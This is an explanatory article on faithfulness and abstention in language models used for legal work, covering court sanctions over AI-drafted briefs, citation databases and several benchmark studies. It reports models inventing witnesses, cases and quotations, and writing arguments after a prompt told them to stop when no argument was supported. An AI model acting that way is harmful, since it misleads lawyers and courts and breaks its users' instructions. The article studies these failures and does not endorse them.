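# Faithfulness and abstention in language models used for law and other high-stakes work

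## What faithfulness and abstention mean in legal work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, generate text from patterns learned in training and from any documents a user provides. Lawyers use them to summarise trial records, find precedents and draft briefs. In this work, a model's statements about the evidence and case law must match the sources, a property researchers call faithfulness. When the material supports no argument, the model should report that instead of writing one, which researchers call abstention. Doctors need both from a model that reads patient records, but failures in law are unusually well documented because judges write public decisions about faulty filings.

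In one of the more serious cases in that record, New Mexico's Supreme Court held a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt on September 9, 2026 over his main brief in a murder appeal. Scarcella (2026) reported the decision for Reuters in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Aarons represented Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. When he took up the appeal in 2025, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He told the justices at a hearing in August 2026 that he had presumed it would generate "a bulletproof summary." He did not verify the output, and the brief he filed "contained false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses," in the court's words. The justices fined him $5,000 and said they would refer him to a disciplinary board. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood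 how far AI could "hallucinate" facts, and called the filing "an honest mistake."

Aarons admitted that four of the witnesses did not exist, at least one of them a supposed police officer, according to the account of the order in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). The order separately lists three other people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. One of them, Danny Stanton, "testified" in the brief that the defendant had threatened him. Cole (2026), in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal*, describes Stanton as invented too, but his place on the separate list suggests he is real. The brief also misrepresented two of the New Mexico Supreme Court's own decisions, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*. The court struck all the briefing, so the written argument in Sandoval's appeal has to start again with a public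 defender.

### Faithfulness, correctness and hallucination

The transcript and case materials that Aarons gave ChatGPT are what researchers call the context, the text a model receives along with the question. In other tasks the context might be a statute, a contract or a set of passages from a search. Everything else a model can draw on is memorised knowledge, which it absorbed in training. A model trained on thousands of court opinions can often state a well-known rule of criminal law without being given a document. It can also produce testimony typical of a murder trial, such as a witness's description of the shooter's clothes, whether or not anyone in this trial gave such evidence.

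An output is faithful when the source material supports everything the output asserts about it. A statement can therefore be true but unfaithful to the source. The brief in the New Mexico case said that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt, which the court identified as apparently fictional. Even if the shooter had worn those clothes, the brief would have been unfaithful, because it presented as trial testimony something that no witness had said, and an appeal court reviews what the trial court heard.

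Correctness is agreement with the law or the facts. The dark pants would have made the statement about the clothing correct by luck, but it would still have been unfaithful. Aarons's transcript was computer-generated, and transcription software gets words wrong. A summary that repeated such an error exactly would be faithful to the transcript but wrong about the trial. A lawyer needs output that is both faithful and correct. Reading it against the source tests only its faithfulness, so the lawyer also has to look beyond the source to test its correctness.

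Hallucination here means content that a model states as fact though neither its source nor the world supports it. This is narrower than the common usage, which covers every false thing a chatbot writes. The four nonexistent witnesses are an example. If ChatGPT had instead supplied a true rule of New Mexico law from memory and credited it to the trial judge, that would be a failure of faithfulness but not a hallucination, because the rule exists. Individual studies define hallucination more narrowly still, usually in terms of what their graders could check, so one study's figure may include errors that another study ignores.

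### Answering and abstaining

Abstention means declining to answer or argue, and saying so, because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient. A model can abstain on one point and answer the rest. For example, a sound twenty-page summary of the Sandoval trial might report that no witness described the shooter's clothing. A vague answer or an argument with a disclaimer at the end does not count as abstention, because the user has to be able to tell that the model found nothing.

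Whether a model should abstain depends on whether the source supports an answer. The model can answer or abstain in either case, which gives four outcomes.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports an answer** | Right choice, if the answer is also faithful | Over-abstention |
| **The source supports no answer** | Over-answering | Right choice |

Over-answering is answering when the model should have abstained, as when a lawyer asks for a precedent on a point that no court has decided and the model supplies one anyway. Over-abstention is abstaining when the source supports an answer, as when the precedent is in the documents but the model reports that it could find nothing. Tests have to count the two errors separately, because a model can eliminate over-abstention by always answering, or over-answering by always replying "insufficient evidence". Most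 attempts to make a model more cautious reduce over-answering but increase over-abstention.

The condition in the top left cell matters just as much. A trial record supports a summary of the trial, so ChatGPT was right to produce one for Aarons, as a model with perfect judgement about when to abstain would have done, but the summary was unfaithful. A model can also fail in both ways on a single point. If it writes a paragraph about the shooter's clothing when the record has no evidence about it, it has both over-answered and been unfaithful on that point. But a model can also over-answer using only true statements. If the record contains no evidence of a threat, an argument that the defendant threatened someone should not be in the brief, even if it cites only real testimony and quotes it accurately.

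The two errors also differ in severity. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) points out that a wrong citation can reach a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention leaves a lawyer with an extra lookup.

### Precedent, and how a citation fails

Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries treat their own earlier decisions as a source of law. A higher court's decision binds the courts below it on the point of law it decided, which is called the holding. An opinion may run to forty pages, but most of them cover the facts, the losing side's arguments and remarks on questions the court did not need to settle, none of which is binding. A lawyer who cites a case is therefore claiming that the court decided a particular point and that the point covers the client's situation. American lawyers often condense the claim into brackets after the case name. Demir gives the example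 "holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store," consideration being the thing of value that each side must give for a contract to bind. To find out whether the claim is true, someone has to read the opinion, then check that no later court has overruled it and that it comes from a court whose decisions count in this one. If the lawyer doesn't do this, the opposing side or the judge has to. If nobody does, a person may lose a case because of a rule that no court made.

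Citations from language models go wrong in three ways. The case may not exist, the quotation from a real case may be invented, or the case and quotation may both be real but the case may not support the point. A search for the case name exposes a nonexistent case in seconds, and a search of the opinion's text exposes an invented quotation in a minute or two. The third error takes the most effort to catch because somebody has to read the case and think about what the court decided.

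Invented cases were the first faithfulness problem in legal work to draw public attention. In June 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* told a New York judge that ChatGPT had tricked them into citing fictitious cases (Neumeister, *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*, Associated Press, 2023). The judge later sanctioned them.

In 2026, all three failures turned up in a Georgia trial court's order refusing Hannah Payne a new trial. Payne had appealed her murder conviction, and the Georgia Supreme Court was reviewing the order. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, that the order contained at least five citations to cases that do not exist and at least five more to cases that did not support the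 point they were cited for, including three invented quotations. Leslie answered at the hearing that the trial court had revised the draft order she submitted. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that she later acknowledged using AI to draft both the order and the state's reply briefs, and that the Supreme Court suspended her from practising before it for six months. Payne's lawyers, the trial judge and the state's lawyers had all had the chance to look up the cases.

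AI tools built for legal research can also produce such errors. In 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed the lawyer Steven Howe from a drug-trafficking appeal after he prepared two briefs with CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw. The judges found that the briefs misrepresented case law and included quotations that appear in no legal authority, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. Products of this kind search real legal databases, which should make wholly invented cases rarer. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 test by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

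### The duty to verify

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, so none of these lawyers could shift the blame to the software. The New Mexico court held Aarons in contempt for failing to verify the brief, not for using ChatGPT. Rule-makers are now specifying what verification involves.

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider adding its AI guidance to the binding rules of conduct. The State Bar's resulting draft, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would add a comment to the rule on candour towards courts. Before filing, a lawyer would have to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context." Another comment would extend this check to authorities cited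 to clients and other parties. Public comment closed on August 6, 2026, and the State Bar had not adopted the changes as of October.

Texas is instead using its rules on court filings. By Demir's account, the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) and related appellate rules would have anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The court took comments until September 1 and said it would then issue a final order. The Texas list matches the three citation failures almost word for word, though California's "taken out of context" better describes a genuine holding that a lawyer has stretched than "fabricated" does. But California's new comment covers only legal authorities, so invented witnesses like those in the Sandoval brief would fall under a lawyer's older, more general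 duty not to make false statements to a court.

### Counting the cases

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps the fullest public count in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When Demir consulted it on October 19, 2026, it listed 2,203 court matters, including 1,264 from 2026, or more than four a day so far that year. MPR News (2025) reported that Charlotin had identified 206 by July 2025, most of them only a few months old. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

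That 42% is probably the most useful number in the database, because a lawyer who only confirmed that each case exists would have missed the misuse of real cases in all 933 matters. The categories overlap, as the Georgia order shows, so the other 58% are not all pure inventions. The share may also be too low. A court that finds one nonexistent case in a brief already has grounds for a sanction and little reason to read the remaining citations closely, so misused real cases are the most likely to go unnoticed.

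These are only the detected cases, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Fake citations that nobody checked, or that the lawyer caught before filing, are missing. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more." The number of cases has risen steeply since then because AI is more widely used, and presumably also because judges and opponents have learned to look for fake citations. The total needed to calculate a rate is also unknown, because lawyers do not generally report how many filings they prepare with AI or how many citations in them were sound. Measuring an error rate requires a test in which researchers choose the questions and know in advance which ones the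 source can answer.

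## The three-ply argument test

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, built a test of this kind for legal argument. They gave eight language models short descriptions of a dispute and two earlier cases, and asked each model to argue both sides from those cases. In a third of the items, the earlier cases had nothing in common with the dispute, and the prompt told the model to say so and stop. The researchers had generated every case themselves, so they knew what each one contained and could check the arguments automatically. Most of the models described the cases accurately in the items that could be argued, but most also produced arguments in the items where they should have stopped.

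### Factors and the programs behind them

All the cases concern trade secrets. The plaintiff claims to have kept valuable information secret and accuses the defendant of getting it by improper means, such as bribery, or of using it in breach of confidence. The experiment's prompt gives the example of an employee who publishes Kentucky Fried Chicken's secret recipe in a cookbook.

The facts that matter in these disputes follow recurring patterns, which researchers in AI and law call factors. Each factor favours one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) identifies five in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade. Three favoured the plaintiff, who won: the plaintiff had taken security measures, the product was unique, and the defendant knew the information was confidential. Two favoured the defendant: the plaintiff had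 disclosed the recipe in negotiations, and other people could work it out from the product.

Factors grew out of HYPO, a 1980s program that argued trade secret disputes from past cases. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) describes it at length. HYPO held 33 cases and compared them along 13 dimensions, some of which were scales. One was the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told the secret, and a higher number favored the defendant. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed CATO at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced the scales with yes-or-no factors, so a person who reads the case decides whether the plaintiff told enough outsiders for the factor to apply. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) gives the example of a company that sent engineering drawings to about 100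 customers and bidders, which was enough. Factors don't distinguish 100 outsiders from 1,000, but they turn a case into a list, and a computer can compare two lists exactly.

CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. The numbers run to 27 because there is no F9.

| Favours the plaintiff (P) | Favours the defendant (D) |
|---|---|
| F2 Bribe employee | F1 Disclosure in negotiations |
| F4 Agreed not to disclose | F3 Employee sole developer |
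| F6 Security measures | F5 Agreement not specific |
| F7 Brought tools | F10 Secrets disclosed to outsiders |
| F8 Competitive advantage | F11 Vertical knowledge |
| F12 Outsider disclosures restricted | F16 Information reverse-engineerable |
| F13 Noncompetition agreement | F17 Information independently generated |
| F14 Restricted materials used | F19 No security measures |
| F15 Unique product | F20 Information known to competitors |
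| F18 Identical products | F23 Waiver of confidentiality |
| F21 Knew information confidential | F24 Information obtainable elsewhere |
| F22 Invasive techniques | F25 Information reverse-engineered |
| F26 Deception | F27 Disclosure in public forum |

Programs such as HYPO and CATO depended on experts to encode cases by hand. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls this kind of model "passé" now that language models can write arguments, but thinks its argument templates can still guide prompts. The 2025 experiment used one of these templates as its prompt and the factors as its answer key.

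### Arguing in three plies

A ply is one side's turn. Bench-Capon and Atkinson trace the three-ply argument to HYPO. In it, one side cites a precedent, the other attacks it, and the first rebuts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with small triples, each containing a current case and two precedents. Here are two of them.

| | Current case | First precedent | Second precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
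| **Arguable** | F4 (P), F5 (D), F23 (D) | Plaintiff won: F2 (P), F4 (P), F16 (D) | Defendant won: F2 (P), F5 (D), F12 (P) |
| **Non-arguable** | F6 (P), F22 (P) | Plaintiff won: F1 (D), F27 (D) | Defendant won: F16 (D), F24 (D) |

In the arguable triple, the plaintiff cites the first precedent, a case the plaintiff won. In both that precedent and the current case, the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information (F4).

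The defendant then distinguishes that precedent by pointing to differences that make it a poor guide to the current case. The earlier plaintiff could also prove bribery (F2), and this one cannot. This plaintiff also has two weaknesses the earlier one did not, an agreement that was not specific (F5) and a waiver of confidentiality (F23). The defendant then cites the second precedent, in which the defendant won. That case shares F5 with the current one.

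In the third ply the plaintiff distinguishes the second precedent. Nobody in that case had agreed not to disclose anything, whereas this defendant had.

Only some differences are worth raising. In the first precedent, competitors could have reverse-engineered the information (F16), which is not true of the current case. A defendant who pointed this out would help the plaintiff, because the plaintiff in the precedent won despite that weakness. According to Bench-Capon, a distinction is useful to the defendant if it is a pro-plaintiff factor that only the precedent has or a pro-defendant factor that only the current case has.

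In the non-arguable triple, the current case shares no factor with either precedent. Neither side can draw an analogy, so the argument cannot begin.

### Ninety triples and an instruction to stop

The test items were much larger than these illustrations. Zhang and colleagues set the generator to a "complexity" of 12, which typically gives each case 11 to 13 factors, or about 36 for a triple. They made three sets of 30 triples. In the arguable set, the current case shared factors with both precedents, and the precedent won by the plaintiff came first. In the reordered set, the precedent won by the defendant came first, so that a model had to check who won each case before choosing which to cite. In the non-arguable set, the current case shared no factors with either precedent.

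The first instruction in every prompt, under the word "IMPORTANT", was the rule for stopping. If the current case had no factor in common with the precedents, the model had to report this in a set phrase and write no argument. The prompt then explained the three plies and gave one worked example with a complete argument. It did not include an example of a correct stop, which may have tipped some models towards arguing.

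The researchers ran the models in May 2025, at the setting that makes output most repeatable. They then gave each argument to another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which listed the factors the argument attributed to each of the three cases. This task is simpler than most given to LLM judges, because the arguments usually name factors by number and GPT-4.1 does not have to decide whether an argument is good. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 was highly accurate in spot checks, but they give no figure.

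### The three scores

The first two scores compare the factors that GPT-4.1 extracted with those in the input. Three counts go into them, each added up over the three cases in a triple:

- N_GT is the number of factors that the cases really have. A factor that appears in two cases counts twice.
- N_H is the number of factors that the argument places in a case that does not have them.
- N_U is the number of factors that the argument places in a case that does have them.

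The formulas are:

Hallucination accuracy = (1 − N_H / N_GT) × 100%

Factor utilization recall = (N_U / N_GT) × 100%

Abstention ratio = (N_SA / N_TA) × 100%

In the last formula, N_TA is the number of triples on which the model should have stopped, and N_SA is the number on which it did. "Hallucination" here means only saying that a case has a factor it lacks. Saying that a case lacks a factor it has does not count.

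The non-arguable triple above has six factors, so N_GT is 6. Suppose a model argues that the plaintiff should win because the plaintiff took security measures (F6) and the defendant used invasive techniques (F22). Both factors are in the current case, so N_H is 0 and hallucination accuracy is 100%. But the model was instructed to stop, so it has failed to abstain. A model that stopped would have cited no factors and also scored 100%. Hallucination accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish a correct abstention from an argument that cites only real factors but should not have been made.

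If the model also places F6 in the first precedent, creating the shared factor that an analogy needs, N_H becomes 1 and accuracy falls to (1 − 1/6) × 100%, or 83.3%. In a full-sized triple with 36 factors, the same error would leave accuracy at 97.2%, so a model can score in the high nineties even when it has invented an analogy.

The score also favors models that write little. Its denominator is the number of factors in the source, not the number in the argument, so a model that mentions few factors has few chances to lose points.

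Recall has a different weakness, which is that a score below 100% does not prove that a model left out something useful. In the arguable triple above, the argument I have just set out correctly places six of the triple's nine factors (three in the current case, two in the first precedent and one in the second), so its recall is 67%. The other three factors would only have hurt the side that raised them.

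### Results for eight models

| Model | Accuracy, arguable | Accuracy, reordered | Accuracy, non-arguable | Recall, arguable | Recall, reordered | Correct stops out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64% | 97.36% | 99.16% | 85.22% | 76.61% | 26 (86.67%) |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.73% | 90.83% | 90.08% | 61.40% | 52.51% | 17 (56.67%) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96.96% | 98.15% | 94.35% | 53.95% | 51.40% | 15 (50.00%) |
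| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38% | 90.26% | 88.94% | 72.61% | 69.58% | 7 (23.33%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.36% | 97.83% | 91.55% | 77.51% | 74.62% | 1 (3.33%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95% | 96.79% | 88.42% | 42.47% | 49.55% | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.45% | 97.21% | 86.69% | 69.47% | 63.77% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.39% | 93.53% | 84.91% | 64.63% | 61.42% | 0 |

When the cases supported an argument, every model scored above 90% for hallucination accuracy. Most of the remaining errors were misattributions, in which a model attributed a real factor to the wrong case. For example, GPT-4o once attributed F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential) to a precedent that did not have it.

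These scores understate the share of false statements. For every 100 factors in the arguable set, GPT-4o-mini placed about 42 correctly and 3 wrongly, so about 7% of its placements were false. The figure is about 12% for Qwen-QWQ-32B and under 1% for GPT-4o.

Recall ranged from 42% to 85%. Some omissions were real failures. Llama-3-8B, for example, left out F7, a pro-plaintiff factor shared by the current case and the precedent the model was citing. But the researchers also capped most models' answers at 500 tokens (words or word fragments), which they considered sufficient. The worked example in the prompt covers only 17 factors, and a full answer about 36 would be roughly twice as long, so the cap may have cut some arguments short.

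Recall fell on the reordered set for every model except GPT-4o-mini. However, neither accuracy nor recall measures whether a model picked the right precedent. A plaintiff's argument could score 100% for accuracy even if it cited a case decided for the defendant.

Skill at arguing did not predict whether a model would stop when no argument was available. Llama-3-70B had the second-highest recall on the arguable set and good accuracy, but it stopped on only one of the 30 non-arguable triples. Llama-4-Maverick used far fewer of the available factors but stopped on 15 of the non-arguable triples.

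### Arguments with nothing to rest on

Zhang and colleagues read all the outputs in which a model failed to stop correctly. In most of them the model wrote a three-ply argument, and in a few it indicated that no argument was possible but did not use the required phrase.

One of GPT-4o's failures resembles the truthful argument in the worked example. It listed F22 and F26 (deception) as support for the plaintiff, and both were in the current case. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, failed differently in one output. In its reasoning, the first step was to look for common factors: "If there are none, I should stop." Its answer then listed F6 and F21 as present in both the current case and the first precedent, although the two cases had been constructed to have no factors in common.

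The model may have failed to abstain because it wrongly identified F6 and F21 as shared by the cases, rather than because it ignored the rule. The rule would not apply to cases that shared them, so the failure to abstain would have started as a failure of faithfulness.

The example also contradicts the paper's conclusion that arguments from failed abstentions "do not exhibit factual misattribution or hallucination," and so do the scores. All eight models were less accurate on the non-arguable set than on the arguable one. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3-8B never abstained, so each of their scores covers 30 arguments. At about 36 factors per triple, those scores amount to four to five false placements per argument.

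The scores are harder to interpret for the models that sometimes abstained. Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as describing the failed abstentions, but do not say whether the averages exclude the successful ones, which would count as 100%. If the averages include successful abstentions, Qwen-QWQ-32B's 90% overall implies only about 77% for the 13 arguments it wrote, and GPT-4o's 99.16% implies about nine false placements in four arguments. If the averages exclude them, GPT-4o made only about one.

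A weaker version of the paper's broader point still holds. GPT-4o could over-answer without being unfaithful, but it often did both, probably because an argument from precedent needs a shared factor, and a model that writes the argument when the cases share none has to invent one.

### How far the results reach

Thirty triples are a small sample. GPT-4o stopped correctly on 26 of the 30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%, and a model that never stopped could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. The gap between GPT-4o and the models at the bottom is too large to be chance, but Qwen-QWQ-32B's lead over Llama-4-Maverick is only two triples and could be.

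The choice of prompt and cases may matter more than the sample size. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) tries a multi-agent method on the same task. In its tests, GPT-4o working alone stopped on none of 90 non-arguable triples. Those cases had only four to six factors each, which should have made the lack of overlap easier to see, and the model had to signal stopping with the word "TERMINATE". It is unclear which difference changed the result from 87% to zero, but a result that varies this much is not a stable property of the model.

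The experiment also does not score over-abstention. A model that always stopped would score 100% for both accuracy and abstention, and only its zero recall on the arguable set would show the problem. GPT-4o did not always stop. Its recall of 85% means it can have stopped on at most about four of the 30 arguable triples.

The generated cases are unlike real ones. They have about 12 factors each, whereas Bench-Capon finds five in *Mason*. In the non-arguable set, a current case with 12 of the 26 factors leaves only 14 for the precedents, so two precedents with 12 factors each must share at least ten. The precedents are then nearly identical, yet the plaintiff won one and the defendant won the other.

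The three-ply test also presents cases as lists of factors, but in real cases a lawyer has to find the factors first. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which studies the same 26 factors in three small open models, describes real cases as longer narratives with disputed facts and information spread across the evidence. A model reading one might miss that someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures, or confuse information that a competitor could have reverse-engineered (F16) with information that a competitor did reverse-engineer (F25). The models' accuracy scores on the test are therefore probably higher than they would be on real case files.

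Most importantly for abstention, the test measures whether a model obeys an instruction to stop. The prompt specifies exactly when to stop, and the model only has to compare lists to check whether that condition is met. It does not have to judge how much it knows or whether the evidence is strong enough. A lawyer who asks for a brief will rarely include a rule for when to stop.

The rule also differs from legal judgement. In the six-factor triple, the plaintiff in the first precedent won with two weaknesses and no strengths. The current plaintiff has two strengths and no weaknesses, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that this plaintiff should win more easily. A model that made this argument would break the prompt's rule, adopted from HYPO and CATO, that a precedent must share a factor with the current case to be cited, but the argument would not be unreasonable.

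The scores are also out of date, because newer models have replaced all eight. Demir's October 2026 results on missing legal authority are more recent evidence about abstention in law.

### Which distinctions matter

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers tested newer models on a harder part of arguing from precedent. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could tell which differences between two cases matter. They used CATO's factor hierarchy, which links each factor to the broader legal concerns it supports. For instance, bribery and deception are both evidence of improper means. If the precedent involved deception and the current case involves bribery, the defendant can point out the difference, but the plaintiff can downplay it because bribery is also evidence of improper means. If the current case has no evidence of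 improper means, the defendant can emphasise the difference.

The researchers turned this into formal rules. Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is strong only if every link in it is. A strong path always gives the concern effective support. A weak path does so unless the same case contains an opposing factor with a strong path to the same concern. When the current case lacks a pro-plaintiff factor that the precedent had, the plaintiff can downplay this distinction if another pro-plaintiff factor effectively supports the same concern. The defendant can emphasise it if none does. Because a factor can support several concerns, both arguments may be available for the same distinction. A distinction is significant only if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

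Each of the three tasks had 253 pairs of cases, with four factors per case. The models received the hierarchy in the prompt, and a conventional program worked out the right answers from the rules.

| Task | Range for the five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List all the distinctions | 100% |
| Say whether one given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed | 64.82% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92.09% (GPT-5) |
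| List all the significant distinctions | 11.46% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 33.99% (Qwen3-thinking) |

A version of Qwen3 that does not reason before answering scored 30.04% on the second task and zero on the third.

The models' perfect scores on the first task show that they could compare two short lists without error. Difficulty with simple comparison is therefore a less likely cause of failed abstentions in models of this generation, though the lists were a third as long as those in the three-ply test and the study did not test whether the models would stop.

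Scores collapsed on the third task partly because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Qwen3-thinking was right about a single distinction 79% of the time. If a pair has four distinctions, as in the researchers' example, and the errors are independent, it would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. But the same calculation predicts about 72% for GPT-5, which scored below Qwen3-thinking, so GPT-5 must have had some further difficulty putting the steps together.

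The title refers to the finding that models wrote more reasoning when they answered incorrectly. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for incorrect answers and 3,081 for correct ones. The researchers suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops without detecting their errors. A simpler explanation is that harder items require more reasoning and also produce more errors. Averages over different items cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

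## Why a legal argument departs from its sources

In the three-ply test, models that argued from precedents with nothing in common with the dispute often invented the shared facts they needed. A model can also depart from its sources when its memorised knowledge outweighs the documents, or when the question omits a material fact, contains a mistake or tells the model which side to take. In long records, the model can lose a detail or attach it to the wrong case.

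### Memorised knowledge against the context

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. The documents in the prompt and the associations learned during training both affect these probabilities. Nothing in the output shows where a word came from, so a lawyer reading a sentence about a witness cannot tell whether it came from the transcript or from thousands of similar trials in the training data.

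Researchers test whether a model follows its context or its memory by making the two disagree. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated and extended an earlier experiment of this kind on 31 open models. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They compared the probability of "London", the answer in the context, with that of "Warsaw", the memorised answer. Across 47,299 such prompts, the models favoured the memorised capital 30% of the time on average. The figure was 58% for a country's official language and 7% for a company's founder, but the smaller models often didn't know the founder and so had no memorised answer to favour.

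Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memorised answers across all topics, but wording could matter far more. Changing the form of the question, for instance to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course", shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim moved all 31 models towards the context. This may be why earlier studies seem to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap between two of them to the quality of the evidence. In a 2021 experiment, models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage, while in a 2024 experiment they followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time. A model therefore has no fixed rate of ignoring its sources, and a rate measured with one prompt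 is a poor guide to its rate with another.

Law is difficult for language models because it changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote, reports that context influences models least on facts that change over time. Statutes are such facts, and courts often have to apply an old version to old events.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models choose the correct version of the law in Chinese civil cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court in 2023 may still have to apply the earlier law to a guarantee given in 2016. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims from real cases and had to identify the governing provisions and their version. All nine scored above 70% when the new law governed and below 25%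 when the old law did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors consisted of applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed.

The models did know the law. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or its predecessor, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about the rules for choosing between versions. A short hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, though Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from about 2% to between 10% and 15%. The dates in the facts were enough to determine which law applied, but without a hint the models rarely departed from their default.

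That default can also lead a model to apply the old law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Perplexity and Meta AI scored 80% to 100% on established doctrines of Indian contract law. On ten cases about amendments made in 2018 and related developments, they scored 70%, 60% and 50%, and tended to reproduce the reasoning that applied before the change. Ten cases are too few to compare the models, but both results are consistent with a model falling back on whichever version its training made more familiar.

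A model given no legal text can rely only on what it learned in training. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German statutes amended after two models' training ended. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. The objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 2025. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Some of these answers were right by chance, because many questions had only two possible outcomes, and neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question.

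The prompt told both models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient. In this condition the researchers provided no texts, so under the prompt's instructions every answer was over-answering. Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. With provisions supplied by a search system limited to the law in force on the relevant date, the models reached the right outcome 83% to 87% of the time, but their reasoning was fully correct in only about half of the answers. Some of the remaining errors may come from the search.

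Following the context can make a model less accurate when the context is wrong, as Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions about how EU laws repeal, extend or correct one another. The models scored 44% to 71% without documents and 68% to 98% with the correct ones. When the researchers altered the documents, for example by changing the date a law took effect, accuracy fell to between 13% and 32%. Most of the models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, even though the prompt allowed them to discount misleading text.

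A model that follows an altered statute is faithful to its context but incorrect. Training it to defer to documents would make it depart from its sources less often, but it would also make it repeat more errors when the documents are wrong. Molfetta and colleagues ran a parallel test in medicine and conclude that this weakness is worse in law, but their scores only partly support that conclusion. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family scored much higher in medicine, at 52% and 55% against about 14% in law, but four of the other five scored lower in medicine than in law.

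### Facts the user leaves out

*Thomson* (2026) tests whether models notice missing facts. In one example, a user asks who is liable for a goat that injured two farmhands but mentions neither the state nor the goat's owner. A model that names a liable party has to assume both.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied whether models meet requirements that software developers leave out of their prompts, such as that a travel assistant should warn about the weather. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite this figure as the rate at which models silently supply assumed values for omitted facts. However, it is a success rate for guessing what a developer wants in travel advice, explanations of computer code and product descriptions, and does not show how often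 a model invents a fact about a legal dispute.

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning When Not to Decide*. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and withheld facts needed for a decision from 56% of them. In one case, a worker quits after the employer cuts the hourly rate from $35 to $25. Under the state's guidance, eligibility depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The description leaves out whether the worker objected and whether the employer cut everyone's pay. A model that grants or denies the claim has to assume the missing facts.

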